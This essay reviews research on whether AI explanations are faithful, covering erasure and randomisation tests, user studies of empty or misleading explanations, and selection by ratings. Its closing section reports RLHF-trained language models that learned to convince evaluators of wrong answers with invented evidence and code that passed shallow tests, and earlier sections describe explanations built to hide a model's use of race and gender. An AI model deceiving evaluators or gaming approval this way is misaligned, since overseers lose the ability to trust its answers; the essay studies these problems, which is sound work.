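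Even someone who knows how a model is built may not be able to tell whether its explanation is faithful. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) studied text classifiers with two parts, a selector that picks out some of the words and a predictor that receives only those words. This design makes the selected words look like a faithful explanation. But the selector could make the decision itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words, for instance by picking words near the start of the text for one answer and near the end for the other.

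To test whether the positions of the selected words could encode a model's decision, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on those positions alone. For film reviews, it predicted one model's decisions 69% of the time and another's 54%, where guessing would give 50%. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used such a code, but it does mean that a rater could know exactly which words a predictor received and still misunderstand how it used them.

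Finally, even if ratings can't show whether a particular letter is faithful, they might be useful on average, if the methods people find convincing also tend to be more faithful. The two-model argument doesn't rule this out, and there is a little evidence for something like it. *LExT* (2025) compared language models' explanations on medical questions. Llama and Gemma scored high on both plausibility and faithfulness, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron scored low on both. But that could just mean some models are better at everything.

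Direct comparisons with people's ratings are less encouraging. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) compared ratings of image explanations with a faithfulness score and concluded that the ratings captured a different aspect of quality. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studied explanations that describe what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Computed measures of their quality were only weakly related to people's ratings, and combining several measures didn't help much. This is less direct evidence about faithfulness, because the measures also cover other qualities.

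Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether raising plausibility also raises faithfulness. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the type of clothing. They then trained models so that the highlights would fall on the clothing. The share of importance on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped rose by at most 1.6 points, and measured faithfulness did not reliably improve. Training on images that showed only the clothing worked better, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This evidence too is indirect, because the study measured plausibility as overlap with the outline of the clothing and did not ask people to rate the explanations.

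Even if ratings correlated well with faithfulness overall, the correlation would probably fail for the models an auditor most needs to find. When a model relies on what people expect, a plausible explanation will often be faithful too, but for a model like the postcode model it can be unfaithful. Researchers also couldn't know that the correlation held for a new kind of explanation without first measuring faithfulness in some other way.

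### Erasure tests

The other ways involve changing the model or its inputs. Erasure, the most common, removes the inputs that the explanation names and measures how the output changes. The usual measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's support s(x) falls when the named inputs R are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is how far s(x) falls when only R is kept, and it should be small. Suppose both of the bank's models give C a refusal score of 0.90 and refuse when the score is above 0.50. The scores might then be as follows.

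| Letter and model | s(x without R) | s(R alone) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income letter, record model | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Income letter, postcode model | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Postcode letter, postcode model | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The officer gave the income letter the same rating under both models, but its comprehensiveness is 0.65 under one and 0.02 under the other.

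The made-up numbers leave out the main difficulty, which is defining "without". A form with no postcode, or a scan with a patch blacked out, may be unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the input is strange, even if the missing part didn't matter. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) notes that this effect is hard to separate from the effect of losing the information.

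The method of deleting parts of an input can decide the result of a faithfulness test, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They produced heat maps for a classifier of breast MRI scans, deleted patches of the scan in order of supposed importance, and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A smaller area is better, because confidence should fall early. When they replaced the patches with black, the best method barely beat a random order, scoring 0.346 against 0.355. When they instead blocked the patches inside the model, so that it didn't process them, the best methods clearly beat a random order, scoring 0.336 against 0.512. Most methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases but differed considerably in measured faithfulness, so the look of a map was no guide to its score.

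One remedy is to delete the features from the training data as well and train a new model, so that the altered inputs are no longer unusual to it. Lyu and colleagues report that retrained image classifiers still did fairly well with 90% of the input gone, which suggests that strange inputs had caused much of the drop in earlier tests. But this tests the new model instead of the one being explained. If the bank deleted postcodes and retrained, the new model might learn to use income and do about as well. The postcode would then look unimportant even though the original model relied on it entirely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) adds that retraining does not directly assess the explanation of any particular case.

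Developers can also prepare a model for masking tests in advance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts a masking test as valid only if the model saw masked text during training. This is sensible, but it doesn't help an outside auditor test a model that was already trained without masked text.

The tests themselves are also hard to check, because nobody knows which explanations are faithful. *F-Fidelity* (2024) addresses this by making an explanation method worse in steps with random noise, so that the right ranking is known. Its erasure test, designed to cope with strange inputs, recovered that ranking better than earlier tests did. Lyu and colleagues have a more basic worry that erasure treats one explanation method, deleting things to see what changes, as the standard for judging all the others.

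Despite this, erasure was still a standard test in 2026. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies both measures to language models, partly because they take little compute and had favoured more faithful explanations in an earlier comparison with four other measures. They work less well for explanations in prose, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out, because a paragraph of reasons doesn't specify which words to delete.

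For prose explanations, researchers can change a whole concept in the input, such as the applicant's religion, and compare the effect on the model's answer with how often the explanations mention that concept. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses such a test. Researchers can also add a misleading hint to the question and check whether the explanation mentions using it. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, this test has become less informative because newer models are less likely to follow the hint.

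### Models with a planted feature

Unlike erasure, building a dataset in which only one feature predicts the label gives researchers a correct explanation to compare with. Lyu and colleagues describe a version for film reviews. Researchers first shuffle the labels so that the text no longer predicts them, then change every article to "the" in the reviews now labelled positive and to "a" in the others. A model that beats chance on these reviews must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation has to point to them.

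In the loan example, researchers could shuffle past decisions among the applicants, then give everyone marked as refused a south-side postcode and everyone else a north-side one, so that only postcode reliably predicted the decision. If the method still produced a letter citing income for a model trained on these records, they would know the letter was false, however well it read.

Passing this test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, as Lyu and colleagues say, because a method that finds one glaring feature may fail on an ordinary model that combines many weak ones. The answer is also less certain when the planted feature is only partly reliable. The shortcuts that Dembinsky and colleagues planted matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of images, so a model could use both the shortcut and the clothing. They had to test the model on images that showed only one or the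 other to find out which it used. One shortcut was a tint over the whole picture, which no mask can separate from the clothing.

### Changing the model itself

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) came close to running the two-model argument as an experiment in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, producing new heat maps at each stage. By the end, nothing the network had learned was left, yet the maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, had hardly changed. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a randomized one can't be showing what the trained one learned.

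The experiment also shows how easily a rater could go wrong. With another method, Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it, no longer matched the original. An edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using any model, produced pictures very similar to some of the heat maps. Raters may well find such a picture convincing simply because it traces the bird.

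In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found serious weaknesses in this test. Pure noise passes with excellent scores, because two random maps don't resemble each other. A faithful method can also score badly, because its maps may be right to stay similar. If the researchers randomise only the upper layers, and the lower layers already ignore the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after. Guided Backpropagation, which had clearly failed the test, did better than several gradient methods when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

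Researchers now mostly use randomisation as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary check, citing its shortcomings. One method in that paper produced nearly identical maps after randomisation.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared explanations of trained language models with explanations of models with random weights. They used a popular method in which a sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's internal activity into features, and a second language model describes each feature in words. A description scores well if it predicts where the feature is active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained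 ones. The random models' features tended to respond to just one or a few words, so their descriptions may have been accurate, but about something trivial.

More precise changes give better evidence. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. To test this, they replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the replacement would probably not have produced that answer. But such work takes a lot of human effort for each prompt.

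Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, are meant to be easier to use on a large scale. One copy of the model turns an internal state into an English description, a second turns the description back into a state, and training rewards the pair when the reconstructed state is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a close match shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the state, just as a nickname can identify someone without saying anything true about them. They would still want an intervention to check what the state does.

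### How faithful is faithful enough?

With so many imperfect tests, it is easy to show that a method is unfaithful somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg expect this always to be possible, since every explanation simplifies. They consider further disproofs unproductive and ask for measures that show when a method is faithful enough to be useful. Researchers could grade a method's faithfulness for each model and task, since it may work for film reviews but not for answering questions. They could also grade it by type of input. For example, the bank's letters might be accurate for applicants with many missed payments but unreliable for people whom the model only narrowly refused.

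Grading an explanation also requires deciding what it means. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight measures into three groups. Some test whether importance scores predict how much the output changes, others test whether altering the named inputs changes it, and the rest test whether the named inputs are enough by themselves. The researchers argue that the explanation's purpose should determine which measures to use and how.

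In a refusal notice, for instance, "removing" an input should mean replacing it with the value from an approved applicant, preferably one who only just qualified, because the notice is supposed to explain why this person fell short. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, whose method Shanklin and colleagues analyse, illustrated the method with a stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. The choice of applicant can change which reasons come first on a notice. The income letter would still be unfaithful whichever approved applicant was used, because the postcode model approves only people who live on the north side, and giving C any of their postcodes would reverse the refusal.

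## Do people rate empty, misleading or wrong explanations as highly as good ones?

If the two-model argument is right, readers will miss a false claim that they could detect only by examining how the model works. The argument doesn't cover other faults, and writers on "bad explanations" often mix several together. An explanation may be empty, misdescribe the model, or contradict something the reader can see. The bank that decides by postcode could send a letter with any of these faults to applicant C, who lives on the south side and has missed three payments. A letter refusing C "because the application did not meet our requirements" is empty. The letter about low income and missed payments misdescribes the model. A letter citing a bankruptcy that appears nowhere in C's file is wrong, and the loan officer can check that in a minute.

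In the experiments so far, people rate explanations much lower when they contain visible errors, but hardly any lower when they are empty. People also mostly don't give lower ratings to explanations that misdescribe the model. The evidence on misdescription is limited, though, because in many of these experiments the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and there was no working model to describe.

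### Explanations that say nothing

The idea that an empty reason can work as well as a real one comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz. A researcher approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information to the request. Langer and her colleagues proposed that people think carefully about a reason's content only if something prompts them to, such as a bigger favour.

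A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no information beyond what the reader already had. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested such explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app (*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, 2019). Thirty people, ten in each group, used it to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third group read that the algorithm used the details to work out calorie needs, and saw the algorithm's certainty about each recommendation.

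On a five-point scale, the median answers to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" were 3 with no explanation, 4 with placebic explanations and 5 with real ones. On six of the eight statements, placebic and real explanations had the same median. Eiband and colleagues conclude that the two may produce similar trust, which is fair for most of the statements. But six of the ten people given real explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three of the ten given placebic ones. Groups of ten are too small to show whether that difference is due to chance.

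The app also recommended salad for lunch, despite the mother's tastes. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The placebic text did have some content here, a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother.

#### Chess lessons

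Neither experiment tested whether people learned anything from the explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with chess puzzles. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles with an AI assistant and then attempted up to five alone. The puzzles were about forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

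After a wrong move in practice, everyone saw the move that the assistant recommended. One group saw nothing else. A second group also read a placebic explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they knew already because the assistant always recommended the best move. The third group read an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers scored each puzzle on speed and accuracy together:

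score = 1 ÷ √(moves × seconds).

People who had read informative explanations had an average test score of about 0.129, compared with 0.102 for the placebic group and 0.110 for the group without explanations. A perfect solution took two moves, so finding it in 30 seconds scored 1/√60, or about 0.129. The placebic group's average is equivalent to a perfect solution in 48 seconds, and the average without explanations is equivalent to one in 41 seconds. The difference between informative and placebic explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but neither group differed significantly from the group without explanations.

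The group given placebic explanations did best during practice, at 0.130, but its performance dropped the most once the assistant was gone. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the empty explanations gave people confidence in the assistant and in themselves without giving them any skill.

After the test, participants rated their satisfaction with the practice section and with the assistant, and how much the assistant's explanations had helped. None of the three ratings differed significantly between groups (p = 0.504, 0.851 and 0.213), though participants rated the informative explanations slightly lower for helpfulness. A researcher with only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the informative explanations.

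But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the ratings were equal, especially with groups this small. Thirty-two people rated the placebic explanations and 35 rated the informative ones. Suppose the informative ones were truly more satisfying by 0.4 standard deviations, which is modest but worth knowing about. With groups of this size, the result would not be significant about 60% of the time. The true difference would need to be about 0.7 standard deviations for an 80% chance of a significant result.

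The test scores also have a weakness because they leave out many of the worst performances. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people hadn't finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. They kept about 56% of attempts in every group, so the filter probably didn't favour one kind of explanation.

Contrary to the researchers' main prediction, people who had read placebic explanations were no more satisfied than people who had read none. The researchers think the explanations may have been annoying, because the rest of the screen blurred each time a new one arrived.

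The explanations in the chess study described the board rather than how the program chose its move. A pawn attacks a king and a rook however the program found the move. The study therefore shows that ratings can fail to distinguish an explanation that teaches something from one that doesn't, but not whether ratings would be lower for a false account of the program.

#### A test for equal ratings

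Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, repeated the comparison with more people and tested directly whether the ratings were equal. The 189 participants, 63 per group, chose the age at which someone should start drawing a US Social Security pension. The right answer lay between 62 and 70 and depended on lifespan, marital status and the size of the benefit. A placebic explanation would only repeat that filing at 70 paid the most. The informative version would add that this person was likely to live long, so waiting for larger monthly payments was worthwhile. These explanations were closer to faithful than the chess ones because the researchers wrote them to reflect the calculator that supplied the answers.

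In the test, people who had read informative explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read placebic explanations and 2.87 years for those who had read none. Again, only the difference between the informative and placebic groups was significant.

To test for equality, the researchers treated any difference of up to half a point on the seven-point scale as negligible. The data narrowly ruled out a larger difference in either direction for satisfaction with the assistant (p = 0.048), but not for satisfaction with the practice section (p = 0.253) or helpfulness of the explanations (p = 0.416). The paper's abstract states that users rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying, but only one of the three ratings supports this.

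That one rating is also mostly about enjoyment. It averages three statements, including one about enjoying the assistant and one about enjoying the collaboration. On statements about whether the explanations had helped, people rated the informative explanations 0.30 standard deviations higher, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.091). Asking whether explanations helped might therefore weakly detect empty ones, and a larger study could test this.

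People's ratings of the experience depended more on how well they had done. Those with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (r = −0.39) and found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.32). They gave these ratings after the test, so some may have credited the explanations for success that had other causes. However, Buçinca and colleagues argue that test scores are no better than ratings at predicting how well a person and an AI perform together.

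Again, the placebic explanations did not satisfy people significantly more than no explanation did (p = 0.607). Langer's result may not carry over easily from people to machines. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which placebic explanations raised trust when participants thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had.

Even so, an experiment that compares an explanation only with no explanation can't separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of showing any text. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend a placebic explanation as the baseline, as do Ooge, Kato and Verbert, who studied recommendations for adolescents in an e-learning system.

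### Explanations that misdescribe the model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built something very like the bank's postcode model and its income letter. Their model predicted which defendants were too risky to release on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and failures to appear in court, and to leave out race and gender.

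The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the jail terms and missed court dates. They built it from readable if-then rules so that they could also find out what people thought of the model itself. Next they generated three explanations, each a different set of if-then rules that imitated the model's decisions. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

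| What the students saw | Uses race and gender? | Uses jail terms and missed court dates? | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 9.1% |
| First explanation | yes | yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | no | no | 70% |
| Third explanation | no | yes | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, so the percentages are rough, and 9.1% is presumably one person in eleven. But the rise from 9.1% to nearly 90% is too large to attribute to chance.

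The students' reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules, which is a sensible thing to look for. But they were judging a false account of the model, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations were correlational and not causal.

All three explanations matched the model's decisions at least 97% of the time. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this agreement "fidelity", which is not the same as faithfulness. They prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. Suppose x₁ is a feature that people accept, x₂ is one they object to, and the two are always equal in the data. The model predicts 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation gives the rule as x₁ ≥ 0. The two agree on every case, but the explanation leaves out the objectionable feature. Similarly, if everyone on the south side had a low income and missed payments and nobody on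 the north side did, the bank's income letter would fit every decision the postcode model made.

In real data, acceptable features rarely predict the forbidden ones perfectly, but Lakkaraju and Bastani also show that a misleading explanation exists whenever they predict them well enough. They produced theirs deliberately, by adapting an existing method to leave out race and gender and favour the features people wanted. Ordinary explanation methods aren't designed to do this, though they could produce a similar result by accident.

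This experiment measured trust in the model with a single yes-or-no question and didn't measure satisfaction with the explanation, so it doesn't directly test a satisfaction scale. It does show that trust can depend more on how a model is explained than on how it behaves. The researchers also let six other students explore the model by requesting different explanations, for instance of how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people judge a model better when they can choose what to ask.

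#### Data scientists with scrambled charts

People who build models for a living might be harder to fool. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists and similar staff at a large technology company use explanation tools, then surveyed 197 more practitioners. The model they examined predicted whether a person in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000. Some participants used a tool that builds the model as a sum of curves, one for each input, which people can plot and read. Others used SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

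The researchers had planted six faults for the 11 participants to find. For instance, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the charts showed a spike in predicted income at that age. The explanation was correct, because the model had learned that 38-year-olds earn more, but the spike was evidence that something was wrong with the data. Only four participants voiced any suspicion about it. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six faults, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

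The survey comes closer than any other study here to comparing a true and a false explanation of the same model, which the validation studies did not do. About half the participants saw charts that misrepresented the model, because the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important and vice versa.

Participants who saw scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw correct charts, by a margin well beyond chance, but they were not significantly less confident that the explanations were reasonable. So they noticed something odd but blamed the model, which was the same one that people with correct charts had seen. They still rated it about as ready for deployment as people with correct charts did, and few participants in any group mentioned suspicions about the model or the tool. One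 participant with scrambled charts combined the inputs into a story about a married, college-educated, full-time worker and concluded that it "makes actual sense".

This comparison had about 100 people on each side, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. A large effect on ratings of the explanations is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. The participants also had an easier task than the loan officer. Scrambling made the charts strange as well as false, which is probably why confidence in the model fell. The false income letter looks normal, so it wouldn't prompt an officer to doubt even the model, let alone the explanation.

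Participants who felt they understood the charts also tended to answer more questions about them correctly (r = 0.49), which seems to favor self-report. But the questions tested chart reading, for example by asking which input ranked third in importance, so a participant who read a scrambled chart correctly got full marks and still formed a false belief about the model.

Expertise helped a little. People with more experience of machine learning were less confident that the explanations (r = −0.17) and the model (r = −0.27) were reasonable. These correlations are weak by the usual standards, though Kaur and colleagues call them strong.

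#### Invented reasons for Eurovision predictions

Today, a false explanation is more likely to be fluent prose from a language model than a scrambled chart. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested such prose on 80 people. Participants guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw predictions supposedly from an AI and could change their answers. The researchers had actually generated the predictions themselves, so that half were right and about half contradicted the participant. For 40 of the participants, each prediction came with a reason that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

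Some of the reasons cited details such as the singer's emotive delivery, although participants had learned that the AI had only the artist, the country and the lyrics to go on. None of the 23 people who commented on the explanations noticed the mismatch. Ten called the explanations plausible to some degree without adding a reservation, five thought them plausible but based on too little information, and one pointed out that they contradicted each other.

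In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the median trust score, on a scale from −2 to 2, was −0.22 for people who saw the invented reasons and −0.55 for those who didn't. But people in both groups adopted the AI's answer only about 8% of the time when they disagreed with it, and those who saw explanations were more pessimistic about its chances of picking the next winner. Only 31 people answered the trust questions, and none of these differences between the groups was significant. The results are some evidence that readers overlook clues that an explanation is invented, but the experiment included no faithful explanations, so it couldn't show whether readers would have rated those higher.

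### Explanations that are visibly wrong

People rate an explanation much lower when they can see that it is wrong. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos of a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions on the dashboard and aloud. Each person watched the same drives three times with different explanations. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, it accurately said in one version that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. In the second, it said it was braking for a cyclist, so the action was right but the reason was wrong. In the third, it said it was merging right to avoid a cyclist, so both were wrong.

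| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking over | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All of these drops were highly significant. The satisfaction question was adapted from Hoffman's scale, and a wrong reason alone halved the average rating. This is good evidence against the view that people will be satisfied with any explanation. Ratings were also lower for more serious mistakes. When the car would have crashed if it had done what the explanation described, satisfaction was about 0.46 points lower than for other mistakes of the same kind.

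Confidence in the driving also fell, although the car drove identically in every version. As in the survey of data scientists, people's doubts about an explanation affected their opinion of the system. Lower confidence isn't necessarily an error here, since a passenger might reasonably worry about a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist.

The conditions made the mistakes unusually easy to catch. Each participant saw every drive with all three explanations, and anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. Kaufman and colleagues chose driving partly because non-experts can spot such errors, whereas only an expert would notice them in medical diagnosis or bird identification. They also cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believed the system.

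In this study, "accurate" means accurate about events on the road. Suppose the car had braked because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle, just as a pedestrian happened to step out. An explanation citing the pedestrian would be unfaithful, but it would match everything on the screen, and passengers would presumably be just as satisfied. The study couldn't include such a case because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. For the loan officer, the result suggests that a letter citing a bankruptcy missing from the file would be rated poorly, while the income letter would not, because it agrees with C's file in every detail.

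#### Odd explanations that may be faithful

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) might provide more evidence that people can spot bad explanations. Sixty students reviewed 40 pictures that a computer had supposedly classified as cats or dogs. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw red boxes around sensible features such as eyes, ears and snouts, and a third saw boxes around background and nondescript patches of fur. Within each group, the classifier was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others.

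Students rated the sensible boxes as much better explanations. The type of box accounted for about half of the variation in ratings, going by the reported statistics (F(1, 35) = 35.37), which is a very large effect. The researchers had arranged for this difference by testing the pictures beforehand on 14 other people and revising or dropping any whose ratings didn't match the intended category at least 80% of the time.

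The students then guessed whether the same classifier would get each of 50 new pictures right, and estimated its overall accuracy. Those who had seen boxes on the background predicted more failures than the other two groups. All three groups had seen the classifier succeed equally often, so the odd explanations had lowered students' expectations. Sensible boxes didn't raise them, since students who saw those boxes gave about the same accuracy estimates as students who saw none.

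But the students had no way to judge whether the boxes on the background were wrong. Nourani and colleagues point out that a real classifier might well rely on a patch of grass, in which case a box around the grass would be the faithful explanation. Their study had no real classifier, so neither kind of box was faithful or unfaithful. The study shows that people mark down explanations that don't match their own reasoning. They could mark down the honest letter to C about the postcode for the same reason.

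### Truthful warnings about weak answers

An explanation could point out a flaw that readers can't find themselves. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) studied systems that search for documents and then have a language model write an answer from them. Participants compared two answers to the same question. The better one drew on relevant passages, while the other covered only part of the topic or came from the language model's memory without sources. Participants chose which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with truthful explanations and chose again. For a weak answer, the explanation might be that it had no traceable origin, or that it focused on one aspect of the topic and might miss others.

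Without explanations, participants trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. In the rest, they preferred the weaker answer or had no preference. Their comments suggest that they often favoured an answer because it was clearer, gave specific examples or offered advice they could act on, whether or not it was well supported.

With explanations, people trusted the better answer more in 165 of the 300 comparisons. So describing a hidden flaw in plain words can change which answer people trust. Links from each statement to its source moved people from the weaker answer to the better one in 27 cases, compared with 23 for a list of sources and 19 for notes on missing topics. But in the other 135 comparisons, people still didn't trust the better answer more. Some dismissed the sources as irrelevant to a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

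The results are less certain than you might expect from 300 comparisons. Only 21 people took part, and the six who completed every set of questions made 180 of the comparisons. Everyone also chose first without explanations and then with them, so some may have changed their answers because the researchers asked again and added a hint.

Łajewska and Balog used only truthful explanations, so they could not tell whether an invented list of sources would have raised ratings of the weaker answer as much as a real one. Participants who didn't open the sources could not have distinguished the two.

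## What happens when ratings decide which explanations win?

People also use ratings to choose between explanations. A bank might have a language model draft ten refusal letters to applicant C and send the one that loan officers rate highest. A research group might keep the explanation method that scored highest in its user study. When ratings don't reliably separate true letters from false ones, choosing by rating is harmless only if ratings and faithfulness are unrelated. If readers dislike the truth about a model, choosing by rating favours false explanations.

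### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two ways of producing explanations. A descriptive method produces the most faithful explanation its format allows, such as the decision tree of at most ten levels that best imitates the model. A persuasive method gives up some faithfulness to suit the reader. Herman counts simplification as persuasive because the right amount depends on the reader, so the word isn't meant as an accusation.

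She worries about how researchers decide which methods are good. Users tend to trust and understand a model better when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, a user study can favour an explanation that matches them, even if it is more complicated and less faithful than the alternative. The methods with the best scores get published, and other researchers copy them. The field may then drift towards methods that suit users' expectations without anyone intending it or knowing what raised the scores.

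Herman made this argument in a position paper, without data, but we can easily calculate how strong the effect would be under simple assumptions.

### How much selection can change faithfulness

Suppose researchers compare n explanations of the same model. Let R be an explanation's rating and F its faithfulness, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

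F = ρR + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of the rating. Picking the best-rated explanation means picking the largest R. This has no effect on Z, which still averages zero, so the winner's expected faithfulness is ρ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. That maximum is about 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100.

| Correlation ρ | Best-rated of 10 | Best-rated of 100 |
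|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.46 | +0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.46 | −0.75 |

The values of ρ, the correlation between ratings and faithfulness, are made up for illustration. With ρ = 0.3, the best-rated of 100 explanations has an expected faithfulness at about the 77th percentile. Choosing directly by faithfulness would gain more than three times as much in standard deviations, and the best-rated explanation would still be less faithful than average about one time in five. With ρ = −0.3, a team that tests 100 versions on users and picks the best-rated one ends up, on average, with a less faithful explanation than a team that tests ten.

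Faithfulness can fall further when researchers imitate the winning explanations. Suppose they make ten variants of each winner, as different from one another as the first ten candidates were, and choose again by rating. If the correlation between ratings and faithfulness (ρ) stays at −0.3, five rounds would lower expected faithfulness by about 2.3 standard deviations.

So the sign of ρ matters a great deal, and researchers know little about it. It is probably positive when some candidates contain visible mistakes, since passengers rated a self-driving car's explanations much lower when the explanations contradicted what was happening on the road. Among candidates without visible mistakes, the sign may depend on the model being explained. For example, officers who find the income letter more convincing than the postcode letter will choose correctly if the bank uses the record model and wrongly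 if it uses the postcode model.

Averaging across models can hide this difference. Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.3 for 80% of models and −0.3 for the other 20%. The average correlation is 0.18, and picking the best-rated of ten explanations raises faithfulness by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Researchers who pooled all the models would recommend choosing by rating, even though this lowers faithfulness by 0.46 standard deviations for the models that decide in ways people don't expect.

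### Training language models on approval

Developers of language models use this kind of selection on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If an answer includes an explanation, the score covers that too.

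In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes answers more correct or only more convincing. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program and students had ten minutes to test it.

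| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Models made up evidence both before and after training, but people found the later fabrications more convincing. One argument for a wrong answer included invented statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

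In the programming task, people's judgements correlated at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. According to the formula above, choosing by a rating with that correlation should improve correctness substantially, provided the correlation stays the same. Training can change the correlation by producing answers that people approve of for reasons other than correctness. The programs produced after training passed the evaluators' few simple tests more often and were harder to read.

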